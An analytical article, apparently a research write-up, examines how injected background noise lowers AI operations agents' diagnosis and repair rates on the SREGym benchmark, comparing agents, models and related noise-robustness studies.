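Claude Code's results under noise were 145 of 169 and 61 of 101. The clean and noisy runs are separate attempts, so nobody can trace 27 particular runs from one group to the other. But apart from two extra repairs, the totals match what one would see if noise had made 27 diagnoses wrong and had not affected repairs. Repair rates rose by a similar amount for Codex and for Stratus with Kimi K2.5, and may well have risen for the same reason.

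This regrouping cannot explain the results of Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, where both repair rates fell. Moving runs out of the correctly diagnosed group lowers that group's rate only if the agent repaired more than 89 percent of them. Adding the same runs to the misdiagnosed group lowers its rate only if the agent repaired fewer than 62 percent of them. Both conditions cannot hold at once, and the agent in fact made 47 fewer successful repairs under noise.

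Since Stratus and Claude Code share a model here, the difference must come from the software around it or from how the two interact. Stratus kept its mitigation rate with Kimi K2.5, so Stratus alone does not explain the difference. However, that version's clean rate was only 40.4 percent, so its rate had much less room to fall. It repaired just 22 percent of the failures it had misdiagnosed, against 62 percent with Sonnet 4.6. In a quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 was unusually good at recovering from a wrong diagnosis, but noise removed much of that ability.

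The comparison also suggests that the grader probably did not reject many good repairs because disturbances were still under way when it checked the system. If it had, the mitigation rate of every agent should have fallen, but the rates of Claude Code and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 did not. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 could still have happened to finish during disturbances more often than the others, but that seems unlikely to account for 47 runs.

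### Results from newer models

The models in this experiment date from early 2026. The GPT-5.4 version, for example, is dated 5 March. Agents built on later models have scored much higher on SREGym's problems, although they were tested on fewer of them.

In October 2026, Cognition released a version of its coding agent Devin for handling production incidents. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, report that it succeeded end-to-end on 100 percent of SREGym-Lite, a selection of 17 faults, with both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 94.1 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol and 85.3 percent with Claude Fable 5.1. Cognition measured these scores itself. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, a competing agent called CloudThinker had also reached 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra by mid-October.

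Some of this progress is very recent. The best published score for Claude Sonnet 5, which became available in Devin a few months earlier, was 45.1 percent, with Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 76.5 percent with Codex. Both the models and the agents differ, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement comes from each.

The 17 selected faults appear to be at least as hard, on average, as the full set of 90 problems. Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 60.7 percent of the full set without noise and 53.7 percent with it, and both figures are higher than Sonnet 5's score on the 17 faults. This comparison assumes that Sonnet 5 is no worse at this work than its predecessor. The scores on the smaller set are also coarse, because each fault accounts for almost 6 percentage points.

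The selection of faults also changes over time. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 21 faults from early September, which the leaderboard had already replaced. Su and colleagues belong to the SREGym project. In their system, an ordinary program collects evidence from the cluster and groups it by component. A fast decision model called Jev then picks the most likely origin and the best evidence from lists of options. The system has no language-model agent. It passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76.2 percent) in a median time of 14.6 seconds and did not attempt any repairs.

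Datadog also used SREGym in October to test Scout 1.0, the model it trained for its investigation agent. The company said that Scout at its "high" setting was competitive with the leading models on the benchmark at half their cost or less, according to *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026). This comparison doesn't give a success rate to compare with the others.

None of these later results is reported with its noise setting, and the setting can't be inferred from the name of the problem set, because any of the faults can run with or without noise. The results for Jev offer one faint clue. Su and colleagues ran each fault five times, and each fault either passed all five times or failed all five times. Disturbances at random moments would normally be expected to change the outcome of at least a few runs, so the noise was probably off, or the program that collects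 the evidence was filtering it out.

The meaning of Devin Oncall's perfect score depends on whether the noise was on, and that information is missing. If it was on, the best agents of October 2026 can solve these 17 faults despite the noise, and the losses in the table describe an earlier generation of models. If it was off, the score shows that the agents can find and repair these faults in a quiet system, but not whether they would lose 10 points, or none, in a noisy one. The four pairs that Clark and colleagues tested offer little help in predicting that loss, since the two pairs with the highest diagnosis rates without noise lost as many points as Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, and the weakest pair lost the fewest.

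Rachleff and colleagues write that models now make the right decisions in contained systems, but that agents "still stop at the first plausible root cause" in real production investigations, where there is far more telemetry. Injecting noise into a test gives agents more chances to make this mistake.

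## Why does noise mislead agents?

The records of SREGym's runs also fit Rachleff and colleagues' complaint that agents stop at the first plausible root cause. Clark and colleagues read those records and report that all the agents they tested took what they call a greedy approach. The agents notice something abnormal, take it to be the cause of the failure and submit a diagnosis. While repairing the system, they interpret new evidence as support for that diagnosis and do not come up with other explanations.

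Noise gives a greedy agent more abnormal things to notice. The agent may blame a restarted container just because it came across the restart early. Noise can also make the right evidence look unimportant. In several cases, agents found signs of the true cause but disregarded them because the signs were unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

### Two wrong diagnoses

In one case that Clark and colleagues describe, the online shop's front end lacks the cart service's address. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Each found something else that looked like a defect and reported it as the cause. Stratus blamed another program, which had a low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed Jaeger, the software that stores the shop's request traces.

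The agent then bases its repair on the wrong diagnosis. If it blames the memory limit, it raises the limit with a kubectl command. This does no obvious harm, but customers still cannot add anything to their carts.

In the other case, SREGym sets an invalid password on Valkey, an open-source in-memory database, while the system is running. A program that depends on the database can no longer log in, so it crashes. Agents often blamed the crash on a memory shortage because the containers had low memory limits.

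These agents had already seen evidence against their theory that memory was short. Before the program starts, a small helper checks that the database accepts network connections. That check passed, but the program's own connection then failed. This suggests a login problem, and a memory shortage does not explain it. In one run, the agent mentioned the command that sets the password several times as a possible cause but still settled on memory.

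In the shop, the agents never looked at the faulty component, so they had no evidence about it. With Valkey, they had the evidence but gave it too little weight. A longer search might have helped in the shop, but probably not with Valkey. Clark and colleagues write that a human engineer could pursue several hypotheses at once, though they did not test any engineers on these problems.

### The same weakness without added noise

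The low memory limits in these cases belonged to the applications, so agents can follow a false lead without any injected noise. (Clark and colleagues do not state whether a disturbance had affected Jaeger.)

Agents misdiagnose many failures even without noise. The four agent-model pairs made 420 wrong diagnoses in 1,080 clean runs and 509 in 1,080 noisy ones, so most of the errors in the noisy runs would probably have happened anyway.

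Some errors have little to do with distraction. In one SREGym problem, a faulty disk returns occasional read errors, and the databases on that machine crash. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each attempted it three times without noise, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22, although a pass requires about 0.78. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy user traffic or poor error handling in the application, and never considered that the disk might be defective.

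A greedy diagnosis can also start from a real symptom of the fault. In another problem, a bad setting makes programs clear unused memory far too often, which slows the application. One agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the front end and a service that did its own work in microseconds. It concluded that a network rule was delaying traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, and the agent never inspected the memory setting.

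Clark and colleagues do not report how many wrong diagnoses in the noisy condition named an injected disturbance, so it is unclear how often agents mistook the noise for the fault. Agents made 89 more wrong diagnoses under noise, but they may not have blamed the noise in all 89.

### Time, reading and tokens

The averages for each pair, shown in this table, give some idea of what agents did differently. "Reads" are kubectl commands that inspect the system without changing it. Each cell gives the clean figure followed by the noisy one. Runs that hit the 30-minute limit count as 1,800 seconds.

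| Agent and model | Seconds to diagnosis | Seconds to mitigation | Reads before first change | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 114 → 171 | 771 → 885 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 812,000 → 464,000 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 675 → 656 | 1,349 → 1,283 | 24.8 → 27.6 | 413,000 → 443,000 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 293 → 314 | 702 → 737 | 21.3 → 23.9 | 1.47 million → 1.71 million |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 176 → 218 | 376 → 398 | 18.9 → 21.2 | 1.98 million → 1.88 million |

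All four pairs made 7 to 12 percent more reads before changing anything in the noisier system. Three also took longer to reach a diagnosis. The increase was 7 percent for Claude Code, 24 percent for Codex and 50 percent for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, although for Stratus this was less than one extra minute. The agents didn't rush when there was more noise, but they didn't become much more thorough either.

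Token use did not change in a consistent direction. It rose by 16 percent for Claude Code and 7 percent for Stratus with Kimi K2.5, and fell by 5 percent for Codex. It fell by 43 percent for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, the pair that lost by far the most repairs.

### Did Stratus fail because it retried less?

Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 attempts at a repair after a wrong diagnosis. With noise, it made 1.61. Clark and colleagues published these counts for Stratus only:

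| Model and diagnosis | Attempts per run | Reads during mitigation | Repairs per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, correct | 1.88 → 1.55 | 17.3 → 13.2 | 47 → 50 |
| Sonnet 4.6, wrong | 3.82 → 1.61 | 66.2 → 21.6 | 16 → 28 |
| Kimi K2.5, correct | 1.79 → 1.56 | 19.3 → 16.4 | 38 → 45 |
| Kimi K2.5, wrong | 1.90 → 1.51 | 26.4 → 21.2 | 11 → 16 |

The last column comes from dividing the share of runs that ended in a repair by the average number of attempts. A run can end in at most one successful repair, so

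repair rate = attempts per run × repairs per attempt.

For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 after a wrong diagnosis, multiplying the number of attempts by repairs per attempt gives a repair rate of about 3.82 × 0.161 = 0.615 without noise and 1.61 × 0.275 = 0.443 with it. Repairs per attempt rose, so the repair rate fell only because the agent made fewer attempts. The same is true after a correct diagnosis, where the agent made 18 percent fewer attempts and its repair rate fell by 14 percent.

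This arithmetic fits the explanation that lost retries caused the lost repairs, but it doesn't prove it. Later attempts are probably less productive than early ones, because an agent reaches them only on problems it has already failed to fix. Cutting them off would raise the average success per attempt even if the noise had also made each attempt harder. Losing retries also doesn't always reduce repairs, since Stratus with Kimi K2.5 lost some retries and repaired no fewer systems.

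Noise also made the agent misdiagnose some runs it would otherwise have diagnosed correctly, and such runs may need fewer attempts, but this can explain only a small part of the change. Misdiagnosed runs rose from 104 without noise to 131 with it. If the 27 extra runs had needed only one attempt each and the others had still averaged 3.82, the overall average would have fallen to about 3.2, not 1.61.

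Stratus may have retried less under noise because its frequent timeouts cut off later attempts. Clark and colleagues don't report the number of timeouts, but the averages allow a rough check. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made 47 fewer repairs under noise. If all 47 of those runs had gone from the clean average of 771 seconds to the 1,800-second limit, the average time to mitigation would have risen by about 179 seconds. It rose by 114 seconds. Timeouts could therefore account for many of the lost repairs, but for all of them only if other runs finished sooner.

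Noise may also have led the agent to believe that a wrong fix had worked. Suppose the agent blames a slow network and changes a network setting. The injected delay ends by itself within two minutes, so when the agent checks again, it finds the network working and concludes that its repair succeeded. It would then stop early instead of timing out. The published results don't rule this out for some of the runs.

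Clark and colleagues take the timeouts as a sign that noise made Stratus investigate much more, but the counts for the repair phase suggest otherwise. After a wrong diagnosis, the agent made a third as many reads with noise as without it and used fewer tokens in total, yet the average run took longer. Either each step must have become slower or the records must be incomplete. Commands may have run slowly on a heavily loaded machine, although Claude Code slowed down by only 5 percent in the same kind of environment. The software may also have failed to log attempts that the time limit interrupted, in which case retries fell by less than the table shows.

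To settle the matter, researchers would need the number of timeouts in each condition, the length of each attempt and the reason each run ended. They could also give Stratus an hour instead of 30 minutes. If its repair rate under noise then recovered, lack of time would be the likely cause.

### What other studies found

Clark and colleagues give examples of the greedy pattern but don't count how often it occurs. Other researchers have classified agents' reasoning failures systematically, but none of them injected background noise, so their results concern the underlying weakness rather than noise's effect on it.

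Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open models on recorded failures from two microservice applications. To study reasoning separately from data handling, they gave the models ready-made alerts and a map of the dependencies between components. All six models answered in a single pass. Five also diagnosed the failures in two other ways, by using tools step by step and by writing a plan and following it.

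The researchers listed 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 of the models' reasoning records. Four kinds were associated with the largest drops in accuracy: settling on one hypothesis too early (anchoring), repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to revise a belief after contrary evidence. A correct answer was at least 45 percent less likely when one of these four was present.

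This supports the greedy pattern, since anchoring and failure to revise a belief are close to what Clark and colleagues describe. But it is only a correlation, and hard cases could produce both more anchoring and more wrong answers. The models were also much weaker than today's best. In the best result on the easier application, the top three guesses included the correct location and fault type in 36 percent of cases.

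None of the 16 categories is specifically about irrelevant signals. Every case had a single fault, and most alerts presumably came from that fault, so the models could anchor on a relevant symptom. In another experiment in the same study, which comes closer to testing background noise, Riddell and colleagues withheld one type of alert at a time. Withholding alerts from request traces often improved the results, by up to about 7 percentage points for the full diagnosis. They describe these alerts as noisy and numerous enough to drown out rare but important signals.

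Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied stronger agents in *Beyond Fault Localization*. They tested ten combinations of agent framework and model on 500 recorded failures of a train-ticket application, for a total of 5,000 runs. Two of the researchers then classified the 154 failed runs of one framework, ThinkDepth.ai. Of these, 50 used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in two of SREGym's pairs, and 104 used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. The two researchers gave exactly the same set of failure labels to 144 of the 154 runs.

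Four of the twelve categories could involve irrelevant signals. A run can belong to several categories, so the percentages for all twelve add up to more than 100.

| Failure | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen | Is the misleading signal irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not compare with a healthy period, so an old oddity looks like part of the incident | 26% | 52% | Yes, if the oddity predates the fault |
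| The agent does not check whether other services show the same spike | 2% | 25% | Sometimes |
| The agent blames the service with the loudest signal | 42% | 33% | Often not, because that service may be a victim of the fault |
| The agent keeps an early theory despite later evidence against it | 28% | 35% | It can be either |

Only one kind of error, failing to compare with a healthy period, clearly involves unrelated signals. It affected about half of Qwen's failed runs and a quarter of Sonnet's. The most common errors were of other kinds. For example, better resistance to noise would not stop an agent from misunderstanding what a measurement means, such as by confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it. Misunderstandings of this kind occurred in 86 percent of Sonnet's failed runs and 62 percent of Qwen's.

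One incident from a different benchmark resembles SREGym's cases. A disk fault on a storage machine slowed some requests. The agent focused on an advertising service that always produced odd signals, which nobody had injected for the test, and never investigated the storage machines.

Since all 154 runs failed, they can't show whether successful runs contain the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues checked this on another benchmark, using 684 runs that included both correct and wrong ones. Wrong runs averaged 3.29 kinds of failure, compared with 0.71 for correct runs, and each of the eleven kinds the researchers looked for was more common in wrong runs.

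*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which covers diagnosis in cloud systems, reports similar behaviour but does not estimate how common it is. Some agents retrieved useful evidence and then misread it or gave it too little weight. Others confirmed that the connections between services were normal but did not go on to check the routing or configuration.

### Comparing the explanations

Greedy reasoning is not the only way to explain the lower scores under noise. The noise might instead bury the agent in text, use up its time or damage the evidence. These explanations make different predictions:

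| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Too much text | Agents that read raw telemetry lose more correct diagnoses than agents that filter it |
| Lost time | Slow agents lose the most, and many failed runs end at the time limit |
| Corrupted evidence | Signs of the true fault are missing or false, so even a careful investigator would often fail |
| Premature stopping | Agents decide with time to spare, and they overlook or dismiss available evidence of the true fault |

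SREGym's results don't fit well with the explanation that noise misleads agents by giving them too much text. Stratus filters the telemetry, while Claude Code reads it raw and used nearly four times as many tokens in the noisy condition. Yet with the same model, each made 27 fewer correct diagnoses. Codex lost slightly more, although its token use fell. The published token counts cover whole runs, so Codex could still have used more tokens before the diagnosis, but the equal losses for Stratus and Claude Code are hard to explain if the amount of text is the main problem.

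Riddell and colleagues' experiment with withholding alerts also suggests that content matters more than length. Removing any one kind of alert gave models less material to consider, but the effect depended on the kind removed. Removing trace alerts often helped. Removing metric alerts made models worse at locating the fault, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points, and removing log alerts made them worse at naming the type of fault.

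A lack of time cannot explain most of the lost diagnoses. Under noise, the three agent-model pairs that lost many diagnoses took an average of 3 to 5 minutes to submit, out of the 30 available. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 was much slower, at 11 minutes, and lost the fewest. A lack of time explains the repairs that Stratus lost with Sonnet 4.6 much better, because timeouts were reported and retries fell. Noise may therefore affect diagnosis and repair differently.

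If the noise corrupted the evidence, the problem would be with the test rather than the agents' reasoning. This explanation does not fit the two cases above, because restarting an unrelated pod does not restore the missing variable or correct the password, and agents in the Valkey case saw the key evidence. But noise could corrupt the evidence for faults with less stable signs. An injected network delay might hide the slow calls that point to an overloaded service. Clark and colleagues did not check whether the noise obscured the fault in each problem.

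Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested how often evidence was missing from recorded failures. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, diagnosed 70 cases from OpenRCA, a public set of recorded failures. They then gave a second agent the right answers and had it search the telemetry for support. The first agent had named the wrong component in 37 cases, and the second found evidence for the right one in 36 of them. The second agent also found evidence for the right fault type in 46 of the 54 cases where the first had named the wrong type. Support is easier to find when the answer is already known, so these figures are upper bounds. They still suggest that agents often fail even when the telemetry contains usable evidence.

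Premature stopping is the explanation that best fits the lost diagnoses. Agents submitted answers with most of their time unused, ignored the faulty front end and dismissed the evidence of a login failure. In the OpenRCA audit, one agent listed the correct service as a candidate, with the correct start time, but rejected it because its problems began later than another service's.

Agents that fail do not necessarily stop investigating early. Lu and colleagues found that failed runs took more rounds of investigation than successful ones. Claude Code on Qwen averaged 63 rounds when it was wrong and 51 when it was right. This shows that an agent can investigate for a long time without seriously considering another cause. It does not show that extra searching is useless, because hard cases probably take longer and fail more often.

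Gopal and Krishnan also deleted a rule that resembles the greedy habit. The rule told their agent to rank possible causes by start time and favour the earliest in the telemetry, whereas SREGym's agents favoured what they came across first. On a second group of 78 cases, deleting the rule raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to 19, fixing 11 cases and breaking 3. This was a single run, and they made no claim of statistical significance.

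Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the rule did harm because some recordings begin with anomalies left over from a previous fault, which are irrelevant signals much like background noise. But when they screened the agent's answers for leftover and long-standing anomalies, the agent solved at most two more cases in any setting they tried, even though the screening used the known answers to earlier incidents. The screening took place after the agent had chosen among the candidates, so it might have helped more at the start of the investigation.

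## Do the amount, kind and timing of noise matter?

SREGym's published results cannot show how agents' success changes as noise increases. The noise schedule is configurable, but Clark and colleagues compared a quiet system with only one schedule, which had two disturbances every five minutes.

Results at only two noise levels can't show how performance changes as noise increases. If an agent settles on the first odd signal it finds, one disturbance may do most of the harm and more may add little. If every disturbance is another chance to make a mistake, the losses keep growing. A team whose system is noisier than SREGym's would need to know which is true before applying the results.

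Three other studies varied the amount, kind or timing of noise. None tested agents on system operations, so they are better evidence of which differences in noise matter than of how large the effects would be in SRE.

### More distracting files

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office and coding work, such as writing a report from several Word documents. Its 200 tasks are built from real sessions on DuMate, an agent platform run by the Chinese company Baidu. The noise consists of distracting files and data, including backups, old versions, duplicated text and conflicting values.

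These distractions do not go away by themselves, so they would not count as noise under SREGym's narrower definition. They are closer to the stale "zombie" resources in SREGym's demonstration paper. An agent that finds an outdated spreadsheet cannot wait for it to disappear and has to work out which version the task calls for.

The lowest of the four noise levels, normal, has only the clutter that users had left in their own folders. The low, medium and high levels add distractions based on about 35, 65 and 100 percent of the files, up to a maximum of three, six and ten files. The maximum always applies in a folder of more than ten files, so "high" noise in a folder of 100 files involves only a tenth of them. Higher levels both involve more files and add more distractions per file.

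The researchers tested five agent frameworks, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. Scores generally fell as the noise increased. The table shows scores at normal and high noise on a scale of 0 to 100. The high-noise scores were calculated from the reported drops in score.

| Agent framework | Normal | High | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 | 1.67 |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 | 20.08 |
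| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 | 18.53 |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 | 10.45 |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 | 9.49 |

A program checks explicit requirements, such as whether a file exists, for 30 percent of each score, and a language model grades the quality of the work for the other 70 percent. The scores are therefore not success rates, and a 20-point loss could mean that the agent failed many more tasks outright or that it did somewhat worse work on most of them.

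The model is the same in every row, so the large differences in loss come from the frameworks or from how well each one works with Opus 4.8. The best four frameworks at the normal level are within 6 points of one another, but the same four are 22 points apart at the high level, where OpenCode moves from fourth place to second. As in SREGym, a quiet test would have hidden most of the difference between agents.

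DuMate, the framework with the smallest loss, is made by Baidu. Several of the researchers who built the benchmark work for Baidu, and the tasks come from DuMate's users. Baidu's engineers may have adapted DuMate to folders like these over many versions. The result may still be right, but an outside test on other people's folders would be more convincing.

DuMate also worked much longer than the others. At the normal level it took an average of 1,039 seconds and 1.56 million tokens per task, compared with 464 seconds and 351,000 tokens for Claude Code. Some of that effort may have gone into checking which files were relevant. But effort alone doesn't explain why some agents lost more points than others, because Hermes lost about twice as many as OpenCode while using almost the same number of tokens.

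The normal level also included noise. Besides the users' own clutter, the test environment had missing software and brief network failures. The losses therefore measure the effect of adding noise to an already noisy environment, whereas SREGym's losses are measured against a system with no injected noise.

### More notifications

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch someone use a phone and offer help without being asked. For example, an assistant that sees a half-finished shopping list and a text message about running out of soap might offer to add soap to the list. The apps are simulated, and GPT-5-mini plays the user. Seven models each ran four times on each of 143 scenarios.

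For noise, they added irrelevant notifications, such as spam and promotional emails, at average rates of two, four and six a minute. The notifications follow a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a fixed average rate. If the average is λ per minute, the chance of exactly k notifications in a given minute is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!.

When notifications arrive at an average of two a minute, about 14 percent of minutes have none and about 5 percent have five or more. The assistant therefore experiences both quiet spells and bursts, whereas disturbances in SREGym follow a regular cycle.

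Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate stayed consistent at all three noise levels, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 got noticeably worse at the higher ones. Claude and Gemini 3 Flash had both succeeded in 42 percent of runs in the main test, so those scores did not indicate that one would tolerate noise better than the other.

Size did not predict tolerance. Among the small open models, Qwen 3 4B held steady and Llama 3.2 3B declined. Gemma 3 4B stayed near zero throughout, but it had succeeded in only 3 percent of runs in the main test and had almost nothing to lose. (All these models are old by now, so the study shows that models can differ in this respect, not which current ones do.)

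The assistants made offers about as often as before, and the simulated user accepted about the same share of them. Where success fell, the assistant presumably failed later, while carrying out the task. Most of SREGym's agents showed the opposite pattern, making fewer correct diagnoses but about as many successful repairs. The simulated user also receives notifications, so noise could lower the score by distracting the user rather than the assistant, but the steady acceptance rates suggest that this effect was small.

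### Which kinds of noise do the most harm?

AgentNoiseBench compares more kinds of noise than the other studies, but again not on system operations tasks. A language model writes the noise. Wang and colleagues ran every model four times on each task.

The 20.8 percent average fall in accuracy that they report is relative to the clean score. Their results table has 25 rows, because several models appear both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Averaging the rows gives the following success rates:

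| Tasks | Source of noise | Clean → noisy (%) | Fall in points | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | Tools | 63.6 → 41.8 | 21.8 | 34.3 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | Users | 63.6 → 56.5 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | Tools | 41.4 → 31.8 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | Users | 41.4 → 33.5 | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| Search | Tools | 36.4 → 29.2 | 7.3 | 20.0 |

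The average fall is about 11 percentage points, or 22 percent of the clean scores. The published 20.8 percent is much closer to the relative fall than to the fall in points. Wang and colleagues' averages for the individual groups of tasks differ from these by up to about 3 percentage points, so small differences between the groups mean little.

The paper concludes that agents are much more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. Its table strongly supports this for customer service, where tool noise did three times as much harm as user noise. The difference was small in VitaBench. Tool noise was worse in 14 of VitaBench's 25 rows, user noise in five, and the two were equal in six.

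Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether an agent can recover what is missing. Because models are trained on a great deal of human language, they can often guess what a vague user meant, but they can't guess the contents of a reservation that the booking system failed to return. Of the individual kinds of noise, failed tool calls did the most harm, lowering the average score to 0.31. Contradictory instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise. Incomplete replies and redundant text had relatively mild effects.

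The worst kinds of noise in AgentNoiseBench are therefore those that remove or contradict what the agent needs to know. Most of SREGym's noise does neither. For example, a restarted pod adds a misleading clue but doesn't hide the missing cart address. However, heavy load on a machine could have the same effect as a failed tool call if it made kubectl time out, and a network delay might hide evidence of some faults. Clark and colleagues do not break down their results by kind of noise, so it is unclear whether pod restarts, delays or heavy loads did most of the damage.

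Problems labeled "tool failure" also vary widely in severity. Nathani and colleagues made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded in 40 to 45 percent of runs at 0.4. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that failed calls are the most harmful kind of noise.

Retries could account for the difference. If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts in a row all fail is pⁿ. At p = 0.4, three attempts all fail only 6.4 percent of the time, so an agent that keeps trying will usually get its answer. If a service stays unavailable, retrying doesn't help. SREGym's disturbances fall between these two cases, because an immediate retry may fail, but a retry two minutes later should work.

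The smaller models' results under tool failure are less clear. Qwen's success rate stayed at 18 to 20 percent. Nathani and colleagues write that Llama's dropped from 20 to 8 percent, but in their main results it averaged only 10 percent with no added failures. If 10 percent is the right starting point, Llama's success rate fell by only 2 percentage points.

### Do reasoning models explain noise away?

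Wang and colleagues also claim that models with step-by-step reasoning are generally less robust than models without it. They read the reasoning records and found that such models often failed to filter out noise, instead treating it as an important signal and building a logical-looking argument around it. They suggest the cause is training on carefully cleaned data, in which models rarely encounter worthless input.

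The behaviour sounds very much like SREGym's agents, which interpreted new evidence as support for a wrong diagnosis. But the claim about robustness does not match the results table. These are the relative falls, again worked out from the averages of the rows:

| Tasks and source of noise | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, tools | 37.7% | 30.6% |
| τ²-Bench, users | 12.5% | 9.9% |
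| VitaBench, tools | 25.7% | 20.2% |
| VitaBench, users | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| Search, tools | 17.8% | 22.4% |

Reasoning models' scores fell less in every comparison except search, in both relative terms and percentage points, even though they started higher.

The two columns contain different sets of models, which could distort the comparison. Of the seven models in both, five lost a smaller share of their score to tool noise in customer service with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 32 percent without reasoning and 22 percent with it. The other two, both Gemini models, lost a slightly larger share with reasoning.

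The disagreement may come from how Wang and colleagues define robustness, which is as the relative change in a score between the clean and noisy conditions. If they recorded falls as positive numbers, a lower "robustness" would mean a smaller fall. Whatever the cause, the table doesn't support turning reasoning off to protect an agent from noise, except perhaps in search. Reasoning models may well rationalise noise in particular runs and still be less affected by it on average.

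The results in the table also make it less likely that the noise was tailored to o3's weaknesses, if o3 was the reference agent. In customer service, o3 had the smallest relative falls of any row, at 19 percent for tool noise and 3 percent for user noise. It lost more than average only in search.

### Noise early, midway and late in a run

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues divided each run into an early, a middle and a late stage and added noise to one stage at a time. They tested models from the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and LongCat families. For most of them, noise in the middle stage did the most harm.

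Their explanation is that an agent is still cautious at the start because it knows little about its surroundings, and has few choices left by the end. In the middle, it makes firm decisions based on the information it has gathered, and it may accept noise as fact. This is plausible but untested, and the comparison between stages is fair only if each received a similar amount of noise.

They looked for further evidence in the models' uncertainty, using 50 runs from six scenarios. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text:

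H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. H is zero when the model is certain and grows as more options seem likely. In clean runs, entropy declined as the agent worked towards an answer. User noise made it high from the first step, while tool noise kept it relatively high from the middle of the run to the end. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation and says little about causes.

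If operations agents are also most vulnerable to noise in the middle of a run, noise scheduled by the clock will affect fast and slow agents differently. Suppose SREGym's first two disturbances begin when the agent does and end after 120 seconds. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 takes an average of 170 seconds to submit a diagnosis in the noisy condition, so the first 70 percent of its investigation would be noisy, including the whole middle third. Claude Code takes 314 seconds, so nearly all of its middle third would be quiet.

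### How much noise do SREGym's agents meet?

A slow agent also meets more disturbances than a fast one. A full 30-minute run can hold about twelve, but only those that arrive before the agent submits its answer matter for the diagnosis.

An agent's exposure to noise depends on when the noise starts, which the published descriptions don't make clear. In their demonstration paper, Clark and colleagues write that the framework injects the faults before launching the agent. In an earlier version of the evaluation paper, they describe the noise as a separate loop that runs on its own schedule while the fault is active. The noise could therefore start before the agent does, at the same time, or later.

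If the loop is already running and the agent arrives at a random point in the cycle, the average exposure is easy to work out. Let T be the time to diagnosis in seconds. A disturbance lasts 120 seconds, so it overlaps with the investigation if it begins at any point from 120 seconds before the agent starts until the agent submits. That is a period of T + 120 seconds. Two disturbances begin every 300 seconds, so the expected number that the agent meets is

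E = 2 × (T + 120) / 300.

The formula holds whether the two disturbances in each cycle happen at the same time or one after the other. It also gives the correct average when runs differ in length, as long as T is their mean. The next table compares this case with two others, in which the first pair of disturbances starts either when the agent does or five minutes later. The columns for those two cases assume that the disturbances in each pair happen at the same time and that the run is of average length.

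| Agent and model | Mean seconds to diagnosis under noise | Noise already running | Noise starts with the agent | Noise starts five minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 170.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 218.1 | 2.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 314.0 | 2.9 | 4 | 2 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 656.4 | 5.2 | 6 | 4 |

At the same setting, the slowest pair faces two to three times as many disturbances as the fastest, or more in the last case. "Two disturbances every five minutes" therefore describes what the framework does to the system, not how much noise an agent had to deal with.

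The last column is probably wrong for SREGym. If the first disturbance came five minutes after the agent started, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex would usually have submitted their diagnoses before any noise began. Yet each scored about 10 percentage points lower on diagnosis with noise. That drop would be hard to explain unless much of it came from a minority of slow runs or from chance.

The number of disturbances an agent meets doesn't by itself determine how many correct diagnoses it loses. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 met the most disturbances and lost the fewest correct diagnoses, although it had fewer to lose. Comparing Stratus and Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 is more informative, because both lost 27 correct diagnoses. If the noise was already running, Claude Code met about 1.5 times as many disturbances as Stratus.

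A simple model puts a number on this. Suppose every disturbance has the same chance q of spoiling a diagnosis that would otherwise be correct. After n disturbances, the share of correct diagnoses that survive is

r = (1 − q)ⁿ, so q = 1 − r^(1/n).

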